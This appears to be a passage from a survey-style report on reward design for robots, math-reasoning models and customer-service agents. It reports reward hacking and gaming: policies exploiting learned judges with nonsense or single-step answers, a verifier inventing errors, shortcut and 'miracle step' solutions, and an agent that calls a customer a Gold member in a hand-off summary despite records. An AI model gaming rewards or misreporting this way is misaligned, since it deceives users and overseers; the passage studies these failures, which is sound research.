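| Pupgo car | 18 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Only part of Grana's lead comes from the short tasks. Without them, its error was still lower than SARM2's, at 0.38 on the aeroplane and 0.50 on the red car.

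Lower error seems to lead to better policies. On the aeroplane and the red car, the researchers cloned a mixture of demonstrations and robot attempts, weighting each movement by its change in progress. With Grana's scores, the robot succeeded in 7 of 12 trials on each task, compared with 5 of 12 for unweighted cloning. With SARM2's scores, it succeeded in 4 of 12 trials on the aeroplane and 5 of 12 on the red car.

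They then added 12 new attempts on each task, all of them successful. An outcome reward would give all 12 the same score, but the attempts still contained hesitations and mistakes. Weighted cloning succeeded in 9 of 12 trials on one task and 8 of 12 on the other, compared with 6 and 5 without weights. None of these differences is convincing alone. Over all four comparisons, Grana's weights gave 31 successes in 48 trials and unweighted cloning gave 21.

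### Misread progress

A progress estimate can also be wrong because the model misreads the scene. Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, used a general vision-language model to track the progress of robots that search rooms for objects and pick them up. To avoid rewarding the same progress twice, they gave a reward only when the estimated progress exceeded its previous maximum.

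One wrong progress estimate can distort this reward. Suppose the robot is looking for a laptop and the model mistakes another object for it, giving estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. The robot receives a reward of 0.8 for the mistake, then nothing when it later finds the real laptop and the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.9. If the reward included every change in the estimate, even the negative ones, the robot would lose 0.7 right after the mistake and could still be rewarded for real progress later.

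Yong and colleagues kept the running maximum but removed isolated peaks. They compared each estimate with the median of its neighbours and discarded it if it was too far above that median. The comparison requires later estimates, so the program can correct the rewards only after the attempt ends. A mistake that lasts for many frames would raise the median and pass the filter.

Misidentifying the stage causes more error than misjudging progress within it. Before any training on the red car, Grana identified the correct stage 69% of the time, and its overall error was 1.38 stages. When Cao and colleagues had GPT-6, a larger general model, choose the stage instead, accuracy rose to 87% and the overall error fell to 0.49 stages. Grana used the same network to estimate progress within the chosen stage in both cases.

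A robot in training can also exploit such mistakes. The gripper fills only a small part of the image, so a network may not detect whether it is holding anything. STDR therefore uses a separate check to confirm a stable grasp before advancing to the next stage. When Yang and colleagues removed this check, the reward advanced too early, and the robot often moved its gripper to the target empty. They warn that their method adapts poorly to tasks whose steps can be done in different orders.

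### Robots that open the drawer and go no further

Even a reward that reflects the scene accurately may guide only the beginning of a task. Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GORDON* on simulated tasks, including putting an item in a drawer and putting two shoes in a box. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached each stage.

| Reward | Drawer open | Item inside | Box open | One shoe inside | Both shoes inside |
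|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, distance between images | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| GraphIRL, distance between object layouts | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Written by hand for the whole task | 100 | 0 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Written by hand for each stage | 100 | 63 | 99 | 74 | 69 |
| GORDON | 100 | 95 | 96 | 89 | 82 |

The hand-written reward for the whole task used exact positions from the simulator. The robot trained with it still opened the drawer every time but never put anything in it, much like the block-stacking robot that added one block and stopped.

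GORDON finds its stages without labels. It represents each frame of 25 demonstration videos as a graph of objects and the distances between them, leaving out the robot. It then learns a measure of how far each graph is from the finished arrangement. During a demonstration, this measure changes little until an object reaches a new place, then jumps. GORDON cuts the recordings at these jumps and learns a new reward for each part.

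The comparison changes more than the reward. Both stage-by-stage versions also train a separate policy for each stage, so learning to place shoes can't damage the skill of opening the box. Each policy trains from starting points near where the previous stage ends, and a motion planner moves the arm into position between stages. The experiments don't show how much each of these differences contributed. GORDON also took the objects' positions and names from the simulator, which a real camera would supply less reliably.

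Dividing the task into stages was not enough by itself. When Protopapa and colleagues rewarded the robot only for getting closer to the end of each stage, it opened the box in 86% of attempts but placed the first shoe in 2.5%, because a shoe can be very close to its place without being in it. When they added a bonus for each stage that a classifier judged complete, success at placing the first shoe rose to 99%.

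## Closing an empty drawer, and rewards that remember earlier steps

A stage classifier can detect whether a shoe is in an open box, but a closed drawer hides its contents. So if the reward depends only on the current image, a robot can earn it by closing the drawer without putting the object in.

If the object is still visible on the table, a good model could detect it. But if it has rolled onto the floor or is behind the arm, no single image can show whether the drawer is empty. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by giving two identical images the average of their correct scores. If a closed drawer is worth 1 when full and 0 when empty, and both are equally common in training, the network learns to output 0.5. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that such an average may match neither of the possible stages.

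*RoboLongR* therefore scores the whole sequence of images so far. It also trains the reward model on artificial examples of stages in the wrong order, because a network doesn't learn which earlier steps matter just by having memory.

### What successful demonstrations leave out

In every successful demonstration, the person puts the object in before closing the drawer. A network trained to predict progress from these recordings can therefore ignore the object and still predict well by tracking the drawer's position or estimating how much time has passed. Adding memory doesn't change this, because the recordings contain no case in which remembering whether the object went in would change the prediction.

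A common test of reward models is whether their scores rise steadily during successful recordings. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, applied this test to a control that reports only elapsed time. It scored a perfect 1.000, higher than any of the 27 reward models they tested, although it never detects lost progress. On most attempts in which progress was lost or the task remained unfinished, nearly two thirds of the models followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. The models had the most trouble with broken constraints, such as a missing prerequisite or a wrong destination, where most did worse than a rule that always predicts progress. The study did not test RoboLongR.

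Human recordings contain few mistakes to learn from. Wang and colleagues marked only 18 stretches of error in 1,953 recordings of people steering a robot to handle parcels.

### Playing demonstrations backward

Designers can make artificial failures from successful recordings. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) play a recording forward to a random point and then partway back. A video of a robot grasping a cup then appears to show it grasping the cup and dropping it. The progress target is each frame's fractional position in the original recording, so it falls during the reversed part. If a 100-frame recording plays forward to frame 60 and back to frame 40, the target rises to 0.6 and then falls to 0.4.

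Zhang and colleagues measured how well the model ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. The rank correlation was 0.82 with reversed frames in training and 0.56 without them. They also marked only the first frame's position, so that the model couldn't read progress from frame numbers. Numbering every frame improved the model's scores on successful recordings of new tasks from 0.79 to 0.85, but reduced the correlation for ranking attempts to 0.71.

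The policy received the predicted progress as a reward at every step, plus a bonus when a person signalled success. On eight new simulated tasks, it reached 79% success, about twice the rate of the best alternative. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%.

Reversed frames teach the model that undoing work lowers progress. But a robot that closes an empty drawer doesn't appear to undo anything, since shutting the drawer is also the correct last step. *RoboReward* (2026) makes other false examples from successful videos by cutting off the ending, so that the video deserves only partial credit, or by changing the instruction so that it no longer matches the video. Neither change removes a step from the middle of a video.

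Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that altered recordings of successes can't replace recordings of real failures. They compared ReWiND and two other reward models with human judgements of which of two attempts was better. Guessing would match the human judgements 50% of the time. The models matched them 72% to 77% of the time on picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% of the time on using tools. In one example, a robot that had been told to avoid a bowl lifted a lid and knocked it into the bowl, and all three models gave high rewards.

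### Putting the stages in the wrong order

RoboLongR cuts each demonstration into segments and swaps two neighbouring ones, so that opening, placing and closing become opening, closing and placing. The target stays the same up to the first misplaced step and is zero from then on.

The target for a correct demonstration is the square of the fraction of time elapsed, so it is only 0.25 at the halfway point. The table shows the targets for a hypothetical 12-second demonstration with three stages of equal length.

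| Time | Correct order | Target | Reordered | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 s | Open the drawer | Rises from 0 to 0.11 | Open the drawer | Rises from 0 to 0.11 |
| 4–8 s | Place the object | Rises from 0.11 to 0.44 | Close the drawer | 0 |
| 8–12 s | Close the drawer | Rises from 0.44 to 1 | Place the object | 0 |

Because of the square, the last third of the demonstration accounts for more than half of the progress. This gives the robot a strong incentive to reach the end, but it also increases the reward for skipping a step if the model doesn't detect the skip.

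The segments need no human labels. In the first round of training, the program cuts each demonstration into equal parts. In the second, it cuts where the first model's predicted progress speeds up or slows down sharply. It also rescales those predictions to run from 0 to 1 and uses them in place of the squared targets.

Reordering creates abrupt cuts in the video, and the model might learn to predict zero after any cut. *RoboLongR* therefore also replaces some stages with the same stage from another successful demonstration and leaves the targets unchanged. These videos also contain cuts, but their stages are in the right order.

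The network can use up to 100 frames directly to determine which steps have happened. It keeps information from earlier frames in a recurrent memory, which it updates as it processes the video.

The reward model learned from 4,000 recordings of real robots and 1,760 demonstrations of 88 simulated tasks. For each new task, the policy first cloned 20 demonstrations, then practised for 200,000 steps with the model's score as its reward at every step.

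During this practice, the program checks whether each attempt succeeded and flags a failed one if its score rose above 0.65 at any point. On the squared scale, a demonstration reaches 0.65 about 81% of the way through, so a flagged attempt must have looked nearly finished. After three flagged attempts in a row at the same task, one training step pushes the scores for every frame of all three towards zero.

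### Results on 18 tasks and a real robot

The simulated test used 18 tasks that were new to the reward model. Nine have a fairly strict order, such as putting an item in a drawer, and the other nine leave more freedom, such as setting a table. The results table gives the percentage of attempts that completed the whole task, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Item in drawer | Strict order | Flexible order | All 18 tasks |
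|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning only | 14.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| Cloning, then a reward only for success | 12.7 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Cloning, then ReWiND's reward | 34.0 | 23.6 | 21.6 | 22.6 |
| RoboLongR | 49.3 | 37.8 | 25.9 | 31.8 |

RoboLongR outperformed ReWiND by 14.2 points on tasks with a strict order and by 4.2 points on the others. This difference would fit a reward that had learned something about prerequisites, but the two groups of tasks also require different movements, which could also contribute to it.

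Only RoboLongR and one other version, which scored 20.1%, corrected the reward during practice. RoboLongR still reached 28.4% without the correction, so the correction explains only part of its lead over ReWiND. Removing the reordered examples lowered success more, to 24.3%, close to ReWiND's result. Removing the recurrent memory lowered success only to 28.9%, probably because the network could still look back 100 frames.

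A separate test compared 180 correct demonstrations with reordered copies. RoboLongR gave the correct version a higher average score in 90% of pairs. ReWiND did so in 55%, which is close to guessing. Both models gave clearly lower scores to videos with reversed frames.

On a real robot, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials and ReWiND in 10. The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only ten trials per task, the results for any one of the four tasks are not convincing alone. On the drawer task, RoboLongR succeeded 7 times and ReWiND twice.

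### What the model may have learned instead

The 90% figure doesn't show that the model recognises an empty drawer. The program makes its false examples from successful recordings, in which the object is already inside when the drawer closes. In the reordered video, the drawer opens, the object suddenly appears inside, the drawer closes, and the object is outside again. The model can give this video a low score because the object jumps, without learning that an empty drawer must not be closed. When a robot skips the step, the object doesn't jump. The ranking test used copies with the same kind of jump as the reordered video.

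The videos with replaced stages only partly rule this out. RoboLongR's average score was 0.05 lower for them than for the originals, compared with 0.40 lower for the reordered ones, so it evidently doesn't penalise every cut. But the replacement stages had to begin and end in matching situations, so objects jump much less at the cuts than they do in the reordered videos.

Recordings of real failures are better evidence. In *RoboLongR*'s examples, ReWiND gave substantial rewards to failed attempts with missing prerequisites. RoboLongR separated these from valid attempts more clearly on three of four tasks, including the drawer. On the board-wiping task, its score still rose slightly at the end of the failed attempt because the scene looked like a finished one. These are individual examples, so they don't give an error rate.

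Reordering can also punish good behaviour. If someone sets down a plate and then a cup, swapping the two produces another acceptable order, but the target is still zero. The flexible tasks improved anyway, so any harm was smaller than the method's other benefits. Similarly, if the robot closes the empty drawer but then reopens it and finishes the task properly, the zero rule would give no credit for anything after the first mistake.

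The correction during practice is even less precise. If the robot opens the drawer correctly and then closes it empty, the final check shows only that the attempt failed, so the update also lowers the score for opening the drawer. The correction can also come late, because any attempt that isn't flagged restarts the count. If a shortcut occurs in 30% of attempts, the chance that three given attempts in a row all contain it is only 2.7%, compared with 73% for a shortcut that occurs in 90% of attempts.

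Like other methods that give the score itself as the reward at every step, RoboLongR can favour stalling just short of the end. Success ends the attempt without the bonus that ReWiND's original method gives. The reported success rates count only finished tasks, so stalling would have lowered them.

The reward model has access to earlier images, but the policy doesn't. The policy can still learn the right order, because it can see whether the object is inside while the drawer is open. Once the drawer is closed, the policy can't tell whether it needs to reopen it. The network that estimates future rewards has the same problem. *MOST* (2026), which gives the policy a memory, compared several versions of that memory. The version that estimated the state of the task from the current image alone did worst on every measure, below even a policy with no memory.

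### Other ways to keep a record

Wang and colleagues trained their progress model on real mistakes instead of artificial ones. Annotators marked errors such as dropped objects in 3,156 recordings of two tasks. During an error, the training target for progress falls about as fast as it had been rising, and afterwards it rises quickly enough to reach the end of the stage on time. The model assigns a probability to each level of progress and outputs the likely level closest to its previous estimate. This avoids averaging two different stages. The model tracked progress on parcels more accurately than SARM, the stage-based model that scored shirt folding. But every recording ends in success, so none shows a robot finishing with a required step missing.

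In their parcel task, skipping a stage can also be correct. If the label already faces up, the robot doesn't have to flip the parcel, and the target includes credit for that stage from the start.

A designer who knows the required order can build it into the reward. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a reward with a small set of internal states and moves between them when particular events occur. For the drawer, the machine could start in state 0, move to state 1 when the drawer opens, and to state 2 when the object goes in. Closing the drawer would earn a point in state 2 and nothing in state 1, even if the final images were identical. A program must still detect each event reliably, and the machine can distinguish only a finite number of kinds of history. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the idea to noisy rewards and learns the machine from experience.

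### Checking inside the drawer

The simplest remedy for the empty drawer is a final check that the object is inside, which a simulator can do exactly. hqfang's *reopen_drawer.py*, written for a drawer task in the simulator that RoboLongR used, imports a proximity sensor and conditions for detecting an object and reading a joint's position. Together, these could confirm that the object is inside and the drawer is shut.

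The check has to read the true state, because a network that judges success from images can make the same mistake as a progress score. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle of several drawers. One group of policies was rewarded with the success probability from Robometer, a general video-based reward model, and another with the simulator's completion signal. The table gives the percentage of attempts that opened the right drawer and the percentage that failed by opening the wrong one. The real robot used the policies trained in simulation.

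| Reward | Simulation: right | Simulation: wrong | Real robot: right | Real robot: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

Training on Robometer raised the success rate, but it also greatly increased the number of wrong drawers, which the success rate alone doesn't show. This happens because most failed attempts achieve almost nothing and score very low. If successes score 0.8, wrong drawers 0.7 and other failures 0.2, the average is about 0.37 with the starting percentages in the table. Successes and wrong drawers both score above that average, so training makes both more common.

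The same reasoning applies to closing an empty drawer. The reward model has to score this mistake below the attempts it would replace, even if the model doesn't recognise the mistake perfectly. Giving zero reward from the first misplaced step onward is meant to achieve this.

On a real robot, the designer has to add a way to see or sense the contents. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of progress rewards that rewards based on the exact state suit simulators and specially equipped workspaces better than ordinary rooms. An extra camera can help. Liang and colleagues found that five reward models that accept several views separately did better with a poor main view plus two others than with one good view alone. None of the 27 models could indicate that the decisive view was missing, and many still indicated progress when the images showed nothing relevant. A robot could also reopen the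 drawer at the end and look.

A correct final check prevents the shortcut from earning the reward, but it doesn't teach the earlier steps. In the *RoboLongR* experiments, practice with a reward only for success produced a slightly lower average than cloning alone. This kind of reward worked much better for Luo and colleagues, whose task had only one stage and whose policies practised for about 5,000 attempts. RoboLongR's budget guaranteed only about 400 full-length attempts per task.

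RoboLongR also needs the final check, since it uses success to end attempts and to find scores that need correcting. But success adds nothing to the policy's reward. A designer with such a check could reward success at the end and use only changes in the learned score as the reward along the way, with the final potential set to zero. Without discounting, closing an empty drawer would then earn nothing in total, even if the learned score were wrong. The *RoboLongR* experiments didn't test this combination.

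## Mathematical solutions graded by answer or by step

A mathematical solution can contain a bad step and still end in the correct answer. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6 in the numerator and the 6 in the denominator. This leaves 1/4, which is correct, but the same method also turns 12/24 into 1/4, which is wrong. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use the 16/64 case to illustrate numerical coincidence, one of six ways they found for a model to get the right answer by unsound reasoning.

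Errors can also cancel out. In an example from *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), Jo is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. A model had to work out how many more hours Jo would need to finish. It correctly found that 120 pages were left, then subtracted in the wrong order and wrote that Jo had read −30 pages in the last hour. In the next line it dropped the minus sign, divided 120 by 30 and got the right answer, four hours.

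An outcome reward gives these solutions full credit. A process reward depends on whether each step is correct, so it could catch both mistakes. But it requires a way to judge the steps, usually another neural network called a process reward model.

### School problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps, using school word problems with whole-number answers. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model in two main ways. In one, the model saw five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each practice problem and trained on those that ended in the right number. In the other, it learned to imitate solutions written by people. The step-by-step feedback in this comparison therefore came from demonstrations rather than from a reward for each step.

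The two versions gave wrong final answers about equally often (23.5% and 22.3%). To compare their reasoning, Uesato and colleagues took 200 problems that each version had answered correctly and had two people check each solution. The raters looked for the first step with a major mistake, meaning that the step stated something false or had to be undone before a correct solution was possible. Any solution with such a step counted as faulty.

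Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models to pick the best of the 96 solutions to each test problem. The outcome reward model learned to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be right. The process reward model learned from human judgements of the steps in 1,560 solutions. The last column of the table gives the average of the two raters, and the range runs from mistakes both raters found to those at least one found.

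| Training | How the system chose its answer | Wrong final answers (%) | Correct answers with a faulty step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Most common answer | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Cloned human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Cloned human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
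| Cloned human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
| Reinforcement learning with the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |

When models were trained on right answers alone, more of their correct answers came from faulty reasoning. One problem asked how many face masks a man used in two days if he used six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two to get 12. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the raters often disagreed. In the first row, they agreed on only a quarter of the solutions that either of them marked as faulty.

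The outcome reward model in the last row had learned only from final answers, but surprisingly, its predictions matched the human labels for individual steps 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the network finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. When they used these predictions as the reward, reasoning errors fell from 12.4% to 5.5% without any human labels for steps. They warn that this may not hold in other subjects, since a wrong step in mathematics seldom leads to the right answer.

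### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected step labels on a much larger scale. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems, stopping at the first wrong step in each. A process reward model trained on these labels gives every step a probability of being correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A solution with ten steps, each 95% likely to be correct, scores about 0.60.

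The researchers tested the reward models on 500 problems, using a fixed language model to write 1,860 solutions to each. Each reward model picked one solution per problem, and a program checked its final answer. The process reward model's pick had the right answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

This is good evidence that the process reward model was better at choosing among finished solutions. But Lightman and colleagues never trained the model that wrote the solutions against either reward model. During such training, a policy can learn to produce whatever the reward model wrongly approves, which a fixed model doesn't do. The test also provides little evidence about the reasoning in the chosen solutions, because it counted a faulty solution with the right final answer as a success.

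The two judges had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They used their large process reward model in place of human labellers. Labels for each step produced the best judge. A single label for whether every step was correct came second, and a label based only on the final answer came last. The single label did better than the final-answer label because it covered every step, and step labels did better still because they also showed where the mistake was.

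Both studies are now dated. By early 2025, a model trained with checks of its final answers solved 95.9% of those 500 competition problems with one attempt at each.

### The case for checking only the answer

That model was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the correct one, and for programming it ran the code on test cases. A second rule rewarded the model for marking off its reasoning from its answer. Nothing judged the reasoning itself, and the model had no prior training on demonstrations of reasoning. The DeepSeek researchers chose this approach because they thought human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

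Over 10,400 steps of training with GRPO, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it learned to check its work and try other approaches. The starting accuracy helps explain why such a simple reward was enough. If every practice problem had been as hard for the model as the average AIME problem, about 93% of its groups of 16 attempts would have contained at least one correct solution. In DeepSeek's earlier trials, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters didn't improve meaningfully on the AIME.

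The researchers give three reasons for not using a process reward model:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. A paragraph may contain one deduction or several, or a guess that the model abandons two lines later.
- It is hard to decide whether a step is correct. Labels from other models may be unreliable, and people can't label enough steps for large-scale training.
- A policy can learn to exploit a learned judge. Retraining the judge to keep up takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

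They accept that process reward models rank finished solutions well, as Lightman and colleagues had found, but in their own large-scale training the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation.

Later experiments support the third objection. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a policy that learned to put its whole solution into one step, because the training formula penalised solutions with more steps. Another policy wrote meaningless text that the process reward model scored highly. Adding a reward for the correct answer helped, but when the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards, training still collapsed at step 365. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), policies again learned to give empty, nonsensical or single-step answers.

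Checking only the answer has drawbacks too. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by an eight-billion-parameter model and found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with the right answer were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in solutions with the wrong answer were correct. An answer-only reward would give all of these steps the wrong signal. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the finished model, DeepSeek added training on readable examples and a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward is a reward for the process, but a program can calculate it by counting words.

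A designer can also use a process reward model to select training examples without using its score as the reward. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested this on solutions from a seven-billion-parameter model. The language model Claude judged that 26% of the solutions with correct answers relied on flawed reasoning. Discarding the half of the solutions with correct answers that the process reward model rated lowest removed 66% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed 50%, so the filter helped only moderately.

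### A verifier for whole proofs

In November 2025, DeepSeek published a method that does judge the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) say they made the change because a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, and because many problems ask for a proof, which has no final number to check. They add that models trained on final answers often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws.

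The first step was to train a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its problems and scores it. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs in the same way, and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its score was to theirs.

This reward had a loophole because the verifier could give a bad proof the correct score of 0 while listing errors that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed errors were real and justified the score. With this check in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before.

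The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. Its reward, provided that it follows the required format, is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its assessment

A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model assesses it accurately and nothing if the model rates it as perfect. With an accurate assessment, a proof worth 0.5 earns 0.62 and a perfect proof earns 1. This scoring therefore rewards the model for finding and fixing errors before it finishes.

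As the proofs improve, their remaining errors become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training examples. The system produces these automatically by generating many reports on each new proof and having the meta-verifier check the errors they list. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reports that give the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If it confirms none of the reported errors, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases are discarded or sent to a mathematician. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

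Shao and colleagues thus got around the first of DeepSeek's earlier objections, since a verifier that scores the whole proof doesn't need it divided into steps. They reduced the labelling problem by automating most of the work. They addressed the third objection by doing the repeated retraining that DeepSeek had wanted to avoid.

The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. To find them, the system started with 64 candidate proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The checks all come from the same model, so they may miss the same errors. If they were independent and each had a 20% chance of catching an error, all 64 would miss it less than once in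 a million times.

These results come from the whole system, including the long search, so they don't isolate the effect of the new reward. Mang and colleagues compared rewards more directly, using a four-billion-parameter model. They scored each solution against a list of criteria written for that problem and used the score as the reward. With this reward, at least one of 1,024 attempts reached the right answer by sound reasoning on 62.6% of AIME problems, compared with 26.7% with a reward for the answer alone.

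The new reward also cut "miracle steps", in which the right answer appears without a derivation, by 71%. Memorized answers are a likely source of these steps. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems where it had made a miracle step. For problems with other kinds of unsound reasoning, the figure was 63%.

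### Right answers and faulty reasoning in 2026

On hard problems, models used to get the right answer much more often than they reasoned correctly. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an analysis of olympiad problems by Mahdavi and colleagues, in which no more than 14.3% of any model's correct answers came with a fully correct solution. For three of the five models, including the original DeepSeek-R1, the figure was zero. In the 2026 study's own tests, this gap was smaller for the largest and best models.

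Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested newer models on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 154 correct answers in total, and 24 of those solutions (16%) contained a false step. The count includes false statements in ideas the model later dropped, so a solution with a false step can still contain a valid argument. The labels are also uncertain, since physicists and language models labelled the solutions separately and agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79% of the time.

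In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts instead of false steps. They counted a solution as a shortcut if it used guessing, numerical search or a remembered formula in place of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. On hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, shortcuts accounted for 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers, 21.0% of GPT-5.5's and 21.2% of Claude Opus 4.7's. The highest figure was 44.1%, for the much older GPT-4.1.

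Some shortcuts are valid mathematics. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby numbers and multiplied sequences of primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the multiplication proves that the answer is right.

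Ren and colleagues used a panel of language models to detect the shortcuts. On a sample labelled by experts, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the legitimate solutions. They conclude that the true shortcut rates are higher than reported. But with those error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions were shortcuts, so the reported rates for the best models could be too high. The sample deliberately included many suspicious solutions, which may have inflated the false-alarm rate. On easy problems, the panel flagged only 2.2% of all solutions.

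Another of their experiments depends less on the exact rates. They told three models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to give up. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost correct answers were therefore ones the models had not properly derived.

### Formal proof

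Even experts need time to find the flaw in a plausible proof. Experts who graded university-level proofs by five leading models for *QEDBENCH* (2026) found many in mathematical analysis that looked sound but had a few subtle, fatal gaps. Formal proofs, written in a language such as Lean, avoid this difficulty because a program checks every inference against fixed logical rules.

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) uses a short example, the statement that if A is true, then B implies A. Written out in full, the proof is:

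1. Assume A.
2. Assume B as well.
3. A is true, by line 1.
4. So B implies A, by lines 2 and 3.
5. So A implies that B implies A, by lines 1 and 4.

If line 3 cited line 2 instead, the checker would reject the proof, because assuming B doesn't establish A. It would also reject a proof that reaches the right conclusion through two wrong steps that cancel out, or one that states a remembered conclusion without deriving it.

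How early a reward arrives and how much of the solution it checks are separate choices. The reward for a formal proof can be a single pass or fail at the end, which arrives as late as a reward for the final number but covers every step. A process reward model can give feedback after each line and still reward nonsense. Uesato and colleagues had suggested that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, which a proof checker nearly provides.

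*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a learned judge, which predicts whether a step is correct, from a program that checks it. Such a program can give feedback on individual steps too, as the hidden solutions did for the command-line agents.

A complete check doesn't make success more frequent, so a model that never passes still needs easier theorems or partial proofs to start from. A proof that passes may also be long and hard to follow. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues note in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) that other researchers have had to develop ways to shorten the formal proofs that language models write.

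The designer must also check that the proof is complete and proves the right thing. Lean lets an author fill a gap with the word "sorry", which produces only a warning, so the grading program must reject any proof that relies on it. The checker also can't verify that the formal statement matches the original problem. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, the whole numbers from zero upwards. Translating a theorem about differences into Lean can therefore change its meaning, and a model could earn the full reward for proving the wrong theorem.

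## Service agents that reach the right outcome by a forbidden route

In much office work, staff can skip a required step and still reach the right outcome, unlike in a proof, where one wrong step invalidates the result and you have to check every step. For example, an airline may require staff to confirm a caller's identity before changing a booking, but if the caller is honest, the booking ends up the same whether or not they ask. Similarly, a clinic receives the same records whether or not the patient agreed to share them.

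Language-model agents now do this kind of work, and developers often test them by comparing the final database with the correct one. That test can't detect a skipped step if the step wouldn't have changed the database. If developers also use this comparison as the training reward, an agent that skips the step gets the same reward as one that takes it.

### Corrupt success

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the correct final state but violates the procedure on the way. In one example, a customer with a delayed flight falsely says she is a Gold member and demands compensation. The agent looks up her profile, which lists a regular membership, but then transfers her to a human colleague with a summary that calls her a Gold member. The test required only that the agent look up the profile and leave the database unchanged,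 so the run earned full marks.

The example comes from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model and uses tools to look up and change orders or bookings. Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on each retail and airline task. GPT-5 then acted as a judge, reading each conversation along with the company's policy. It checked whether the agent:

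- followed the policy in its actions
- described the policy correctly
- did what it said it had done
- reported data accurately
- respected the customer's wishes
- answered every question

A run passes the stricter test only if it succeeds at the task and passes all six checks. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed each test.

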